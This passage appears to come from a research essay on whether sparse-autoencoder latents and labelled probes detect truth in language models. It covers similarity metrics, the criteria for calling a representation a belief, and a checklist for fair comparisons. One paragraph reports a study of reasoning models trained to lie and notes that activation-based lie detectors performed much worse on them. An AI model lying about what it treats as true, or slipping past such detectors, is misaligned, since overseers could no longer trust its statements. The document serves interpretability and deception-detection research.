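They prove that decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, and the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, suppose one SAE has a single latent for true statements, and another has six latents with that same decoder direction, each of which fires on true statements about one of six equally common topics. The general latent and any topic latent have a decoder similarity of 1 but an activation similarity of √(1/6), or about 0.41. Any two topic latents also have a decoder similarity of 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire together.

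Activation similarity matters most for detecting false statements, and decoder similarity matters more for steering. Researchers who report that two SAEs share a truth latent should therefore specify whether the latents have similar activations, similar decoder directions, or both.

### Discovering unknown concepts

SAEs may also be the wrong tool for finding truth. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting or steering known ones. In the tests where SAEs did worse than simple baselines, a researcher had chosen the concept in advance. In the successful cases, researchers used SAEs to discover concepts, such as which properties of headlines predict how much readers engage with them, and what a model represents before it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet.

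An unreliable latent also does less harm in discovery than in detection, where every case it misses is an error. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, the researcher can label the headlines directly and check. That test doesn't depend on the latent, even if the latent missed half of the protest headlines.

This defence partly works for truth. Researchers can name truth in advance and have labels for simple facts, so it isn't very surprising if a probe trained on those labels beats a latent from an SAE dictionary, which is meant to describe everything in the activations. The SAE may still be useful for finding out what else the model represents.

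However, truth doesn't fit neatly into either category. The original reason for avoiding labels was that people may be unable to judge statements on hard topics. They know what truth is, but not which of those statements are true. Discovering features without labels doesn't help much, because someone still has to label the statements for the final check. The headline example also uses labels, since researchers selected latents by how well they predicted measured engagement.

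Peng and colleagues attribute poor detection partly to the information an SAE loses in reconstruction. For truth-related tasks, results from probes on many latents suggest this loss is only a small part of the problem.

SAEs could still help determine what a truth probe detects, which the four accounts leave open. A researcher could look for latents that predict the probe's score among statements with the same truth label. If a latent for formal writing predicted the score well, the researcher could test the probe on formal falsehoods and informal truths. The researcher doesn't need to know the correlate in advance, and the labels needed to check it are easy to obtain.

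Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs must fail on known concepts, and they cite newer methods that do better. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. This is a strong objection for anyone who wants to detect falsehoods, since falsehood is a known concept.

### Whose idea of truth the labels carry

So far, the labelled probe has been the standard for judging SAE latents. But its labels record what the researcher considers true, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model has beliefs.

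*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested contrast-consistent search and Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probe, and found that both failed to generalise in simple ways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that the labelled probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations, even when the probe had some training on other negated sentences.

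They argue that adding negations fixes only part of the problem. Training labels require settled facts, and for settled facts many other properties coincide with truth. A correct statement about the capital of France is also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. If one of these properties agrees with truth on 98% of a dataset, a probe that detects that property perfectly will have 98% accuracy. Few researchers would suspect that such a probe was detecting something other than truth.

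The two properties differ on disputed questions, such as whether people have free will, but these questions have no agreed labels. Labels are therefore least useful for checking the probe on the statements where its output would be most interesting.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, to some degree, before researchers treat it as a belief:

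- Accuracy: it should usually be right on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should give compatible scores to a statement, its negation, its rewordings and its combinations with other statements.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work across domains. A direction whose sign flips with the subject doesn't count as one way of reading.
- Use: the model should use it when deciding what to output.

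Accuracy alone is too weak a standard, because a representation of something that merely coincides with truth can meet it. Coherence alone is also too weak, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as consistent as truth. Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that no representation in a language model meets all four standards. If none does, they think it would probably be unhelpful to say that the model has beliefs.

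None of the standards depends on whether a direction was learned from labels, so a sparse-autoencoder latent could in principle meet them better than a labelled probe with a higher AUROC. When the two classify a statement differently, the label shows which is factually correct, but not which is closer to what the model treats as true. On Kantamneni and colleagues' grammar dataset, for example, a latent learned without labels did better than the labelled probe on sentences whose labels seemed to be wrong.

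To separate these possibilities, researchers need models that treat known falsehoods as true, or that say the opposite of what they treat as true. *Did You Lie?* reports that most existing models trained to lie don't clearly meet the second condition. The study therefore trained 13 reasoning models and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed something different from what they stated. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector can therefore work on prompted lies by detecting something other than a conflict between what the model treats as true and what it says.

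### Conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison between a labelled direction and an unsupervised feature can support a conclusion about the model only if the two differ in few other ways. The following conditions would remove most of the alternative explanations:

1. Count all the labels. If a probe has 1,000 labelled statements and a latent was chosen by its description, the gap mostly measures the value of 1,000 labels. A fair test gives both methods the same labelled statements, including those used to choose a latent, a sign, a layer or a cut-off. A separate test can then measure what each method achieves without labels.

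2. Read the same activations. Both methods should use the same model, layers, tokens and statements. If one method can search all layers or read every token, the other should be able to do so too. Probes on the reconstruction and on its error should accompany probes on the latents.

3. Select and test on different statements. Suppose 16,384 latents have scores unrelated to truth and to each other. On 50 true and 50 false statements, the best of them will still have an AUROC of about 0.74 if either sign counts. On 500 of each, it will have about 0.58. New statements would bring both figures back to about 0.5.

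4. Put random baselines through the same procedure. A random direction chosen in advance is too easy to beat if the real latent is the best of thousands. Baselines should include the best of equally many random directions, probes trained on shuffled labels, SAEs trained on a model with random weights, and a classifier that sees only the wording.

5. Use several dictionaries. The comparison should cover different sizes, numbers of active latents and random starting weights, and should report single latents separately from combinations. It should also give the spread of results, since the best of ten SAEs says little about a typical one.

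6. Test transfer in cases chosen in advance. These should include negated statements, new domains and statements on which likely correlates of truth are misleading. Each result needs its own AUROC, and both methods should have the option of training on several domains.

7. Compare interventions of equal size. Researchers should match how far each method changes the activations and report the effect of random changes of that size. They should measure correct answers as well as changed ones, and ask whether statements are false as well as whether they are true, to catch interventions that only promote the word "True".
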